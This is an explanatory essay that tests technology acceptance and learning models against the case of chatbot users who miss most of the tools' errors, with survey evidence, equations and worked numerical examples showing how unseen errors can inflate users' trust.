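# Do technology acceptance models predict that chatbot adoption corrects itself when users cannot see errors?

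## What technology acceptance models are, and what self-correcting adoption would require

Technology acceptance models are theories that explain people's decisions to use a computer tool by what they believe about it. The best known is the technology acceptance model (TAM), published in 1989 by the American information-systems researcher Fred Davis, which focuses on two beliefs, that the tool is useful and that it is easy to use. Researchers have since extended TAM many times and applied it to email, online shops and, more recently, chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chatbots are a difficult case for such a theory because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones, and users often cannot tell them apart. Whether people will cut back on a chatbot that is less reliable than they think depends on whether its errors change what they believe about it.

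In 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to popular chatbots. ChatGPT wrongly answered that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to most EU countries, according to The Guardian's *UK consumers warned over AI chatbots giving inaccurate financial advice* (2025). If a traveller buys a policy because of that answer and her trip goes well, nothing on the trip shows her that the policy was optional. She has lost the premium, but if she thinks of the chatbot at all, she probably remembers it as having kept her out of trouble.

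Users are more likely to discover another error from the same test. The testers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" (an ISA is a tax-free savings account), and Which? found that neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the figure, though the allowance is only £20,000. A saver who followed the advice could well learn of the mistake from the bank or the tax authority. The testers caught both mistakes because they already knew the answers, which most people who ask a chatbot don't.

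### Two beliefs and a questionnaire

*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) introduced two scales for predicting whether office workers would use a program, at a time when researchers had few validated measures. Perceived usefulness is a user's belief that a system improves their performance, whether or not it does. Perceived ease of use is the belief that using the system takes little effort. Each scale is scored from a person's answers to six statements.

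Davis tested the scales in two studies with 152 users and four programs. Answers to the six items on each scale were very consistent with one another (reliabilities of .98 for usefulness and .94 for ease of use), but users who are mistaken about a program can answer just as consistently. Usefulness ratings correlated at .63 with reported use in one study and at .85 with expected use in the other. The correlations for ease of use were lower, at .45 and .59, and the results suggested that ease matters largely because it makes a system seem more useful.

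In the form that later researchers usually test, the beliefs produce an intention and the intention produces use. Stripped to its core, the model is a pair of equations:

Intention to use = a × perceived usefulness + b × perceived ease of use + error

Perceived usefulness = c × perceived ease of use + other influences

Researchers estimate the weights a, b and c from questionnaires and expect all three to be positive. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, set out the same three paths for shopping websites. They reason that users choose rationally, so the more a site helps them do what they want, the more they will use it.

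However, intentions and self-reports can differ from actual use. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996) describes a study that measured people's beliefs about an email system and then their actual use of it 15 weeks later. TAM predicted intentions well, but self-reported use seemed a doubtful substitute for measured use. The paper suggested adding experience to the model, which matters here because a tool's errors would have to enter the model through users' experience.

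*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) merged TAM and seven rival models into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), TAM's most influential successor. UTAUT explains use by expected performance, which TAM calls perceived usefulness, and by expected effort, social influence and practical support.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

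Trust entered these models when researchers turned from office software to online shops. A shopper cannot monitor a distant seller, who, as Gefen and his co-authors noted, might charge unfair prices, misuse card details or convey inaccurate information. They found that trust in the seller mattered as much to experienced online shoppers' intention to buy as TAM's two beliefs did. Pavlou (2003), in *Consumer Acceptance of Electronic Commerce*, also added trust and risk to TAM.

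In a companion study, *Inexperience and experience with online stores*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub found that trust alone affected the intentions of people who had not yet bought from a store, while both trust and perceived usefulness affected those of returning customers. This suggests that trust substitutes for experience until customers have some. Experience with an online shop is informative because customers see whether the parcel arrives, whereas someone who returns to a chatbot remembers that it answered, which is much weaker evidence.

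Gefen and colleagues also define "trust" in a way that fits chatbots poorly. In a footnote, they exclude trust in a technology because a technology can be capable and reliable but cannot have integrity or goodwill. Yet capability and reliability are most of what one wants to know about a chatbot. Engineering research on autopilots and plant controllers is the better source. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because other factors affect whether one leads to the other. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on.

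Applied to chatbots, trust is a user's willingness to depend on an output without having checked it, and reliance is acting on the output. A clerk who has misgivings about a chatbot's summary but pastes it in anyway to finish by six relies on it without much trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, the share of its outputs that are correct on the tasks in question. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust.

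Trust is calibrated when it matches the chatbot's average accuracy. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten and its user believes that, her trust is calibrated, but she may still not know which answers are wrong. Identifying them requires discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones case by case.

### What a user can check

How much a user learns from a chatbot depends heavily on what she asks it for. She can check some outputs at once. She can see immediately when code fails to run, though she may not notice when it runs but computes the wrong thing. Errors in a recipe or a spreadsheet formula are often almost as quick to spot.

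Other outputs can be checked with some effort. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, and a doctor can compare a dose with a standard reference. University of Wisconsin researchers found that answers from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, included a dangerously high drug dose and misinterpreted research, according to the UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). A clinician can look up the dose in a minute, but would have to read a study to discover that a summary of it is wrong, and busy clinicians use the tool to avoid that reading. A tool's design also affects how much work checking takes. In a test on Thai drug questions, *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot listed the websites it drew on, while the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini then in use gave no citations, so a reader had to find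 sources from scratch.

Users cannot judge some other outputs at all, even after acting on them. Economists call goods and services like this credence goods. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples, because a patient who recovers does not know whether he needed the pills. Much advice is also of this kind, including the traveller's insurance policy and a supplement that a chatbot recommends for tiredness that would have passed anyway.

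Omissions are especially hard to catch. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports that Copilot and Gemini gave highly accurate but only moderately complete answers to patients' questions about cancer drugs. A patient can look up a statement that seems odd, but she won't know to check for a missing warning unless she already knows it should be there.

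Whether a user can spot a chatbot's error depends partly on the user. A pharmacist may be able to check instantly an answer about two medicines that a customer couldn't judge. Accuracy also varies by subject. In the Thai test, ChatGPT was fully correct on general product information and adverse effects, but all three chatbots did poorly on children's medicines and on dietary and herbal supplements. A user who forms an opinion of a chatbot from questions she can judge may carry it over to questions she can't, where the error rate is different.

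### The case for self-correction, and its four links

There are good reasons to expect users to correct themselves. People drop tools that fail them, and a chatbot is easy to leave. Someone who asks it several questions a day gains experience quickly, and she doesn't need to catch every error. A few are enough if they teach her roughly how often the chatbot is wrong and about what. Users also hear about errors from each other. On this view, wide and lasting use is itself evidence that a chatbot is useful.

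In September 2025 Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults. About half of those who used AI to search for information trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two thirds of frequent users. Frequent users may trust the tools more because experience has shown them that the tools are reliable, but the same figures would appear if trusting people simply use chatbots more, or if heavy users receive many answers whose errors they never see. Davis himself warned that people may adopt a system they overrate.

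Self-correcting adoption is use that falls, or becomes more selective, without outside intervention, when a system is less reliable than its users believe. It requires four things to happen in order:

1. An error occurs: the chatbot gives a wrong output on something the person uses it for.
2. The user notices, either at once or through outcome feedback, which is information after the fact on whether the output was right or the decision went well.
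3. The user lowers his or her belief in the tool.
4. Use changes: the person asks less, checks more, or stops using the tool for the kind of task where it failed.

Noticing errors seems to be the step most likely to fail with a chatbot. An unseen error is a wrong output that the user does not recognise as wrong, then or later, and the detection rate is the share of errors the user notices. If a chatbot errs one time in five and a user notices a quarter of the errors, it will seem to her to fail one time in twenty. Even if she is attentive, open-minded and good at arithmetic, she can still end up thinking far too highly of it.

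The detection rate also depends on trust. Lee and See review experiments in which operators whose only job was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures, while operators who had other tasks and a highly reliable system missed more of them. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. Lee and See describe a loop in which people monitor highly trusted automation less, so their trust can keep growing even when faults occur now and then. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. The crew discovered the error when the ship ran aground, but much chatbot advice is never followed by an event that would reveal an error.

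A user who notices an error may still not change her beliefs about the chatbot. She can blame her own wording or bad luck. She may also draw only a narrow lesson from the error. In the plant-control studies that Lee and See discuss, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. That was sensible in a plant, but it is less clear what someone who catches a chatbot inventing a court case should conclude about its tax advice. Hearsay can also push belief the wrong way. Lee and See mention an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to alarms, until gossip that understated the false-alarm rate undid the effect.

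People can keep using a technology after they come to think less of it. A later version of UTAUT added habit, the tendency to use a technology automatically. *Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023) reports that this version explains 74% of the variation in people's intentions to use a technology but 52% of the variation in their use. Some employers also expect people to use a tool whatever they think of it.

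Correction has failed when a person would use a chatbot less, or only for other tasks, if he or she knew its actual reliability. Continued use alone does not show this. Checking takes time, and Lee and See allow that it may be appropriate to rely on imperfect automation even though some outcomes will be wrong. For example, a person who uses a chatbot for pub quizzes, knowing that it misstates one date in thirty, has nothing to correct.

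Whether acceptance models imply this chain and whether the chain actually holds are separate questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on the other. A survey which finds that people who trust a chatbot intend to use it more supports the step from belief to intention, but it doesn't show whether the trust was deserved or whether an error ever reduced it. Even if the models leave errors out entirely, people might still correct themselves through checking habits that no questionnaire measures. A model could also assume that users learn from experience and be wrong about users who see almost no sign of the errors.

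## What the acceptance models say about errors users do not notice

TAM does not assume that users are right about their tools. In the closing discussion of his 1989 article, Davis warns that beliefs about a program may not match reality, so people may overrate a program or ignore one that would help them. He considers acceptance undesirable when a system does not actually improve performance, and he calls for research into why people's beliefs about performance so often disagree with the facts.

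Davis did not say that people overrate a program less as they use it more, and his two studies could not have shown it. In one, 112 employees of an IBM laboratory rated an email system and a file editor and reported how much they used each. In the other, 40 business students spent about an hour with two graphics programs and then predicted how much they would use them at work. Each person rated each program only once, so he could not see whether ratings changed with use. He also did not measure whether the programs improved anyone's work.

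Usefulness ratings correlated more closely with use among the students than among the employees, although the students had only an hour's experience. This is partly because the students predicted their use instead of reporting it, and people tend to keep their stated opinions and plans consistent with each other. Still, the result shows that ratings can closely match intentions after very little experience.

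Davis's usefulness scale also does not mention accuracy. Its six statements cover working faster, job performance, productivity, effectiveness, making the job easier, and overall usefulness. Leaving out accuracy was reasonable for an email system. But a clerk who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot in ten seconds, and never finds out, can correctly agree that she works faster and also agree with the other five statements.

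### Where actual reliability enters the equations

Besides trust, later researchers added the perceived quality of a system's output to TAM. With both included, the model looks roughly like this:

Intention to use = a × perceived usefulness + b × perceived ease of use + g × trust + error

Perceived usefulness = c × perceived ease of use + h × trust + q × perceived output quality + other influences

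The "error" in the first line is statistical and covers whatever the model leaves unexplained. Neither line includes the chatbot's actual reliability, so its wrong answers can change predicted use only by changing what the user believes about the chatbot or how much she trusts it.

Acceptance researchers do not supply an equation for that step, and the argument needs one. Suppose that a user counts every output as correct unless she has recognised it as wrong. Then:

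Perceived share correct = 1 − detection rate × (1 − actual reliability)

The chatbot in the earlier example, which erred one time in five and seemed to err one time in twenty, fits this equation. Suppose an update lowers its accuracy from 80% to 60%, and its user still notices a quarter of its errors. It now seems to her to be right 90% of the time instead of 95%, so her estimate has fallen by 5 points while its accuracy has fallen by 20.

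Now let perceived output quality equal this perceived share, and let trust rise with it at a rate t. Substituting into the equations gives the effect on use:

Change in intention = detection rate × (a × q + a × h × t + g × t) × change in actual reliability

The terms in brackets represent the ways her impression of the chatbot's accuracy affects her intention to use it. A better impression can make the chatbot seem more useful, either directly or by raising her trust, and the added trust can also affect her intention directly. The detection rate multiplies all these effects. If she notices no errors, the rate is zero and her predicted intention stays the same, however inaccurate the chatbot becomes. Adding another belief to the model adds a term inside the brackets, but the detection rate still multiplies the total.

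Suppose a coding assistant is wrong 10% of the time and every error crashes the program, while a research assistant is wrong 20% of the time and its user notices a quarter of the errors. By the same arithmetic, the coding assistant seems to be right 90% of the time and the research assistant 95%. If the two are otherwise alike, the model predicts more use of the research assistant, even though it is wrong twice as often.

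A careful user may know that she misses some errors and rate the chatbot as less useful because of it, perhaps after reading a news story about invented court cases. TAM allows for this, because her adjustment could count among the "other influences" on usefulness. But TAM does not predict the adjustment, and she would have to guess its size because she has no record of the errors she missed.

### Perceived output quality in TAM2

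In *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2000), Venkatesh and Davis tried to explain what determines perceived usefulness. Their extended model, TAM2, includes social influences, such as whether people who matter to the user think she should use the system. It also includes the system's relevance to her job, the quality of its output, and "result demonstrability", which is roughly how easily she can see and describe what using it achieves. The study followed 156 people at four organisations, two of which required employees to use the new system. TAM2 accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in perceived usefulness and 34% to 52% of the variation in intentions to use the system.

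Errors would seem to enter TAM2 through output quality, which the model includes as the user's own judgement of the output. A wrong answer lowers that judgement if the user notices the error, but may raise it if she does not and the answer is well organised and confident.

Venkatesh and Davis surveyed people before the systems went into use and again after one month and three months. The model held up at all three points, which is good evidence that it describes how people form opinions of a system. But this also means that perceived output quality could have an effect in the model before people had seen much output from their daily tasks, so an opinion about quality need not rest on a record of results.

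Result demonstrability can also mislead with chatbots. Their results, such as a finished memo, a summary of a long contract or an itinerary, are often very easy to see. A user can show them to a colleague and explain how much time the chatbot saved. It is much harder to see whether the summary left out a clause, because the summary alone does not reveal the omission.

A user may also think less of a chatbot because a colleague caught an error and told her about it, even if she has noticed none herself. Adoption can correct itself this way, but only if somebody notices the error. This effect may weaken with time. Gefen and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, expect other people's opinions to count for less as customers gain experience of their own. If most of a chatbot's errors go unseen, warnings would then lose influence while the user gained experience that made the chatbot look better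 than it was.

Acceptance research contains a case in which experience brought users' beliefs closer to the facts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Computer Users Accept New Systems* describes a study in which Venkatesh surveyed 246 employees of a retailer, an estate agency and a financial firm about a new system. Straight after training, people's general attitudes to computers largely determined how easy they thought the system was to use. Over the next three months, the system's objective usability also began to influence their judgment.

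People learn how easy a system is by using it, because they notice when they struggle with a menu. A chatbot's user therefore learns quickly and correctly that it is easy to use. TAM2 has no comparable objective term for usefulness. Because ease of use raises perceived usefulness in TAM, the user's accurate belief about ease can help sustain an inaccurate belief about usefulness.

### What trust is built from

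An unreliable source ought to lose its users' trust, but whether adding trust to the models solves the problem depends largely on what produces that trust. Gefen and colleagues tested this by surveying 213 business students about the online book or CD shop where they had last bought something.

Structural assurances, such as guarantees, a telephone number and an outside body to complain to, had the strongest influence on trust (a standardised weight of .37). The impression that the site worked as such sites normally do was second (.33), followed by the belief that the seller had nothing to gain by cheating (.18). An easy-to-use site also raised trust. Familiarity with the seller had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for these other influences.

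Experience was still relevant. Familiarity predicted trust quite well (.49) when the researchers left out the other influences, and they concluded that it worked through those influences. They suggest that customers familiar with the site may mainly have understood it better, which is different from having checked that the seller is honest.

For chatbots, the corresponding influences would be a well-known company, an interface that behaves as expected, and answers that are easy to get. All of these can be present when the answers are wrong. They may give a user good reason to think the company will not steal her card details, but they are little evidence that the chatbot gives the right dose of a medicine.

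Trust also affected intentions to use the shop, with a weight of .26, compared with .40 for perceived usefulness. So if errors did reduce trust, the model would predict less use. But trust also raised perceived usefulness. If the same is true of chatbots, a trusting user will rate the same answers as more useful than a wary user will, and that higher rating will add to her intention to come back, even if the answers contain errors she hasn't noticed.

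Gefen and colleagues come closest to claiming self-correction when they discuss their study's limits. The students in the study happened to choose trustworthy sellers, and the researchers suggest that greater familiarity with an untrustworthy seller would probably reduce trust. They did not test this, and it depends on whether customers notice the misconduct. A customer will notice a parcel that never arrives and probably a fraudulent charge on her card, but a shop could share her data for years without her knowing.

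They also write that people with little first-hand information can come to trust too much. Citing experiments by Davis and Kottemann, they write that merely observing something can inflate trust even when the observer gains no evidence about it.

### Disappointment as a corrective

The best case for self-correction in this literature comes from models of why people keep using a system after adopting it. Vedadi and Warkentin (2016) explain that these models rest on an idea from marketing that customers compare a product with their expectations and come back if they are satisfied.

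Bhattacherjee applied this idea to software in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001) and tested it in a survey of online banking users. In his model, users compare their experience with their earlier expectations, and he calls the result confirmation. Confirmation affects satisfaction and perceived usefulness, which together determine whether people intend to continue using the system. Usefulness also affects satisfaction. A customer who expects too much of a system should therefore be disappointed, think it less useful and use it less.

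This is close to the chain that self-correcting adoption requires, and there is evidence that users' beliefs do change. In *Understanding Changes in Belief and Attitude Toward Information Technology Usage*, Bhattacherjee and Premkumar (2004) followed students over time as they used either computer-based training or a tool for building software quickly. In both settings, the gap between expectation and experience, and the resulting satisfaction, were critical to explaining how the students' beliefs and attitudes changed. The students' open-ended comments supported some of the statistical results. Acceptance research therefore allows for first impressions to change.

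But the experience that users compare with their expectations is the experience as they perceive it:

Confirmation = perceived performance − expected performance

A user might expect a chatbot to be right 90% of the time when it is right only 80% of the time. If she noticed every error, she would be disappointed, because its accuracy would be ten points below what she expected. If she notices only a quarter of the errors, the chatbot seems to be right 95% of the time, and she is pleasantly surprised that it is five points better than she expected. The model then predicts that she will find it more useful than before and be more inclined to keep using it. Her experience with the chatbot should have corrected her belief about its accuracy, but it has moved that belief further from the truth.

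She would have to notice more than half of the errors to be disappointed at all. In general, a user is disappointed only if the share of errors she notices exceeds the error rate she expected divided by the actual error rate. Very inflated expectations are therefore fairly easy to lower, which favours self-correction. Someone who expects the chatbot to be wrong only one time in a hundred will be disappointed if she notices more than a twentieth of the errors. But her expectations can settle above the chatbot's actual accuracy. If she continues to notice a quarter of the errors, her estimate of its accuracy falls from 99% to 95%, and she has no further reason to be disappointed although the chatbot is right only 80% of the time.

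The review *Expectation Confirmation Theory* reports that negative experiences affect satisfaction more than positive ones, which could make up for errors that go unnoticed. A user who notices a quarter of the errors would reach the right estimate if she counted each one as four. But she would do so only by luck, because the right multiple depends on the share of errors she misses, which she doesn't know. The multiple would also differ between recipes and tax advice.

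The same review also describes the opposite tendency. Because the performance of complex technology is hard to evaluate, people may rely on their prior expectations when they decide how satisfied they are. The harder a chatbot's answer is to judge, the more a user's satisfaction with it may depend on her opinion of the chatbot before she asked.

*Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* (Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal, 2014) compares six models of how expectations and experience combine, using data from 1,113 people at two points in time. The six include one model where only experience counts and one where only expectation does, but an "assimilation-contrast" model did best. In that model, people tend to interpret a small gap between expectation and experience to fit what they already thought, and to exaggerate a large one. An earlier paper from the same research, *Expectation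 Confirmation in Technology Use*, adds that the direction of the gap matters as well as its size.

If this holds for chatbots, users who detect few of the errors will perceive a smaller gap and will also tend to explain that gap away. A single glaring failure might instead put someone off a chatbot that is quite reliable. Such a correction would depend on how striking the error was, which may have little to do with how often the chatbot is wrong.

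Bhattacherjee tested his model on online banking customers, who, like online shoppers, can see results, such as whether a payment went through. Their satisfaction therefore depends partly on whether the system works. The model may predict equally well which chatbot users will continue, even if their satisfaction depends less on whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

### Feedback, and when people stop looking for it

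Critics have long complained that acceptance research is static. Benbasat and Barki published a well-known critique in 2007, as did Bagozzi, who had helped to develop TAM. Davern (1996) had already made the complaint very directly in *When Good Fit is Bad*, objecting to researchers' "snapshot view". Researchers asked users to evaluate a system at one moment and used the answers to predict use, although those evaluations were based on earlier use. The theory included this feedback loop, but few researchers studied it.

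The objection is right about much of this work, though it doesn't fit the later longitudinal studies. A defender of self-correction could also answer it by adding an arrow to TAM from use back to belief. Ghazizadeh, Lee and Boyle's 2012 automation acceptance model adds such feedback, from use to trust. Whether this feedback leads to correction depends on whether users notice errors. Trust can fall when they do, but it can also rise with every answer that merely looks right, as in the loop that Lee and See describe.

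Davern gives another reason to expect checking to decline. He borrows a model of learning in which a person acts on what she knows, sees how it turns out, and adjusts, repeating this until she is satisfied that what she knows fits the task. Then she stops exploring. In this model, people learn because they perceive a poor fit, so a person who wrongly believes the fit is good stops learning too soon.

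One of his examples is a university administrator he calls Arthur. Arthur had learned an old spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, and when his employer replaced it with Excel, he kept using the old menus, which Excel offered as an option. Sorting a table by two columns took him twelve steps with those menus, compared with seven using Excel's own. Arthur thought Excel suited him well, and because he never explored its own menus, he was unlikely to discover what else it could do.

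Arthur's mistake did little harm, and he could have found it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was more serious. According to the analyses that Davern draws on, the crew read their instruments as well as they could, but the instruments did not adequately represent what was happening inside the plant, and the crew could not see it directly. Davern distinguishes between how well a person understands the picture a system presents and how well that picture matches reality. The crew understood the picture well but still got the state of the plant wrong because the picture did not match it.

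Chatbot users can easily be in this position. A summary of a medical study can be clear without being faithful to the study, and a reader may take its clarity as a sign that it is right. Davern makes a related point about executives, who often wait a long time to learn how a decision turned out and in the meantime may rely on the more immediate but incomplete feedback that the system provides. Someone who asks a chatbot whether its last answer was correct is similarly relying on feedback from the system.

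Davern's evidence is thin. He relies on anecdotes and other people's case studies, and he acknowledges that his claims need further testing. A nuclear control room is also very different from a chatbot, which people can question or compare with a search engine in a few seconds. But the cases make it plausible that satisfaction, like trust, can lower the detection rate, which the equations treat as fixed. He also cites research on such accidents which found that correcting the mistake usually took someone with a fresh viewpoint, and that would count as outside intervention rather than self-correction.

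He also mentions a remedy. Hedberg and Jönsson, who studied how managers use information, had proposed "semi-confusing" systems that would keep people from settling into a comfortable view of their business. They were responding to bank executives who had been given a system capable of new kinds of analysis and used it to print their old reports. A chatbot company seems unlikely to advertise such a feature.

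### Whether users' ratings can stand in for performance

If users could reliably judge how well a tool serves them, unseen errors would be much less of a worry, because continued use and high ratings would be decent evidence that a chatbot works. Information-systems researchers have argued about whether users can judge this since well before chatbots, because organisations spend heavily on software and find its benefits extremely hard to measure. Many researchers have used users' ratings in place of a direct measure.

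In *Understanding User Evaluations of Information Systems* (1995), Goodhue examined the practice of judging systems by user ratings and found the evidence for it surprisingly weak. He argued that this was partly because researchers used "user evaluations" to measure many different things and had no theory connecting the ratings to performance. He proposed asking users about task-technology fit, meaning how well a system's characteristics match what a user needs for a task. He expected better fit to improve performance. He also expected users to be able to judge fit, and a survey of 259 users in nine companies strongly supported this.

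This is the strongest evidence in the acceptance literature against the pessimistic argument, and Davern's anecdotes do not refute it. People clearly know a good deal about whether their tools suit their work. An accountant, for example, can say whether a system holds the figures she needs and whether she can get them before the end of the month.

A user can know whether a tool suits a task without knowing whether its answers are correct. She can judge whether a chatbot's answer addresses her question, arrives quickly and comes in a form she can use, but whether she can judge its correctness depends on what she asked. A programmer's rating of a chatbot's code therefore contains more information about accuracy than a patient's rating of its advice about cancer drugs, even if the patient answers just as thoughtfully. Goodhue's result supports asking users about things they can observe, but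 not about the correctness of answers they can't check.

Defenders of TAM can fairly say that none of this is a flaw in the model. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* describes its purpose as explaining and predicting why users sometimes accept and sometimes reject systems, which is different from measuring whether they benefit. Davis likewise treated beliefs as causes of behaviour, not as measures of how well a system performs. People act on mistaken beliefs as readily as on correct ones, so a model can predict behaviour from beliefs without identifying which are mistaken. A company could use a TAM questionnaire to predict fairly well how many employees will use a chatbot next year, without any data on the chatbot's accuracy.

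The defence works only as long as people use TAM for that purpose. Suppose one group of employees uses a reliable chatbot because they correctly think it is useful, while another group uses an unreliable one because they wrongly think it is useful. If both groups give the same questionnaire answers, TAM predicts the same use for both. It predicts that the second group will cut back only if their beliefs change, and it gives no reason why unnoticed errors would change those beliefs.

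## Mathematical models of users who learn only from errors they see

Mathematical models of learning explain how experience with a tool turns into a belief about it, which TAM and its successors don't. One of the best-known results from these models supports self-correction. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) illustrates it with restaurants. People return to restaurants they like and avoid those where they ate badly. A diner who overrates a restaurant goes back, eats a few mediocre meals and changes her mind. A diner who underrates one after a single bad evening stays away, so she never finds out that it is usually good.

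Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect, after someone who burns a hand once and then avoids the stove even when it is cold. They showed that people who repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones.

If people can judge a chatbot by using it, as they judge a restaurant by eating there, those who think too highly of it will keep using it and discover their mistake. Most of the misjudgements that last will be underestimates. For example, someone who gave up on a chatbot after trying it once and catching it inventing a reference will not notice if later versions do so less often. On this view, overtrust corrects itself, and the bigger worry is that people miss out on a useful tool.

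*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) extends the result to people who use a disappointing tool less without dropping it entirely, as most do. In its example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if her average is positive but only once more if it is negative. On average, the ten extra results shrink an initial average of +1 to about +1/6, while the one extra result shrinks an average of −1 only to −2/3. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59% end up with an average below zero, even though they all calculate their averages correctly.

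Denrell proved that the bias arises with any distribution of payoffs, as long as learners sample more after better first results. The bias shrinks as the samples grow. Bayesian learners, who weigh evidence exactly by the rules of probability, are right on average. But when payoffs and initial beliefs follow normal distributions, most of these learners still underestimate the option.

All these learners observe the payoff every time they try the option. A programmer whose code crashes also sees the result, so the hot stove effect is a good reason to expect self-correction in her case. The traveller who bought unnecessary insurance also used a chatbot, but she learned nothing about its accuracy from using it.

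Denrell and March warn that people who adapt slowly or imprecisely are less likely to reject a good option too soon, but more likely to persist with one that is poor in both the short and the long run. This applies to a user who sees few of a chatbot's errors, because she will adapt slowly however willing she is to learn.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

People are often very confident in judgement that research has found to be poor. To explain this, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth proposed a model in *Psychological Review* in 1978, in which people make a choice based on a judgement and later use the outcome to assess that judgement.

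Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, give the example of a manager hiring people. She usually can't see how the applicants she rejected would have performed, so she judges her own skill by the people she hired. If most applicants would have done well, most of her hires will succeed even if she chose at random. Hiring people may also make them better at the job, for example because the firm trains them. In the 1978 model, people could learn and keep unjustified confidence under a wide range of such conditions.

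Chatbot users can receive the same kind of encouragement. Someone who takes a supplement a chatbot recommends for tiredness that would have passed anyway will feel better, and she won't see how she would have felt without it.

Einhorn and Hogarth also review experiments by Estes in which people remembered outcomes as counts rather than rates. Working out a rate takes more effort because people must also keep track of the times the event did not happen. A chatbot user may well remember the three errors she caught last month without knowing whether she checked ten answers or three hundred.

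Finding out whether a judgement is right can also take time or money. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can predict which customers will tip well and gives those customers better service. If better service brings bigger tips, his predictions will come true whether or not he has any insight. He could test himself by serving some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, but if his judgement is good, the test will cost him tips. A chatbot user faces a similar choice when deciding whether to check an answer she already believes. If the answer is right, she gains only a little more evidence about the chatbot for the time she spent.

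### When trusted tools get fewer checks

Denrell's theorem also implies that learners who sample an option less after good first results overrate it on average. People are unlikely to treat a restaurant this way, but when a chatbot's errors are hard to see, users sample its accuracy only by checking its answers, not by using it. If chatbot users, like the operators in Lee and See's review, check a tool less when they trust it, those with a good first impression will collect the least evidence against it.

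Suppose that a chatbot is wrong 15% of the time and that each check shows for certain whether an answer is right. Users check two answers, then one more if both were right or ten more if either was wrong. After two checks, 72% of users have seen no errors, and their final estimates of the error rate average 5%. Those who found an error check enough answers to bring their estimates back towards the truth. Across all users, the average estimate is 9.6%, and 61% never see an error.

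The checks in this illustration are always accurate, so users misjudge the chatbot only because of when they stop checking. A Bayesian user would know that three correct answers are weak evidence and would adjust her opinion less. But under Denrell's assumptions about normal distributions, most Bayesian users would still overrate the chatbot if they checked it less when their opinion of it was higher.

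### A worked example of the decision to check

Real checks miss some errors, and users have to decide whether checking is worth the time. The numbers in this example are invented.

A user asks a chatbot 1,000 questions, and it gets 150 of them wrong (15%). One error in ten comes to light unaided, which makes 15. She checks a fifth of the answers at random, and those include 27 of the other 135 errors. A check catches only half of the errors it could find, so checking reveals 13 or 14 more. If she counts every other answer as correct, the error rate she sees is:

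0.15 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 2.85%

Now suppose that an undetected error costs her 10 and a check costs 0.5. Checking an answer that has raised no suspicion pays if:

share of errors a check catches × believed error rate × cost of an undetected error > cost of a check

With these numbers, checking is worthwhile only if 0.5 × believed error rate × 10 exceeds 0.5, which means she must believe that more than 10% of such answers are wrong. She believes about 3% are, so she stops checking. She then sees only the errors she notices without checking, and the error rate appears to fall to 1.5%. She now considers the chatbot more reliable, although its actual error rate has not changed.

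Stopping her checks was reasonable given her belief, but it was a mistake. Of the 985 answers in which she would see no error without checking, 135 are wrong, or almost 14%. Each check would have saved her 0.69 on average and cost 0.50.

Even checking every answer at the start would not have helped, because she would have seen an error rate of 8.25%, below the 10% at which checking seems worthwhile.

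| What the user does | Error rate she sees |
|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 1.5% |
| Checks a fifth of answers and counts the rest as correct | 2.85% |
| Checks every answer, catching half of the errors that don't surface unaided | 8.25% |
| Scores only a random sample of fully checked answers | 15% |

The user in the last row picks 200 answers at random, checks each thoroughly enough to catch any error, and calculates the error rate from only those 200. She should find about 30 errors, which gives the true rate of 15%, with a margin of error of about five points. She treats unchecked answers as unknown, whereas the first user treats them as correct. If she used ordinary checks on her random sample, she would estimate an error rate of 8.25% and wrongly conclude that checking isn't worth the effort.

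A thorough check like hers may cost much more than 0.5, and for some advice no check would settle whether it was right. But she needs to check this thoroughly only occasionally, and only for the kinds of question where a mistake would matter.

The first user's failure also depends on the values assumed. If each check caught 60% of errors instead of half, checking would be worthwhile above a believed error rate of 8.3%. A user who began by checking everything would see a rate of 9.6% and keep checking. If the loss from an undetected error were 40, checking would be worthwhile above 2.5%, so the user who sees 2.85% would keep checking and have reason to check more. Self-correction is therefore more plausible where errors cause greater losses and checks catch more of them. Estimating how many people behave like either user would require laboratory tests of feedback and records of real checking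 habits.

### Gans's model of blind adoption

Both users in the example assume the chatbot has a single error rate, but a chatbot can answer one question correctly and fail on a similar-looking one. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, bases an economic model of adoption on this unevenness.

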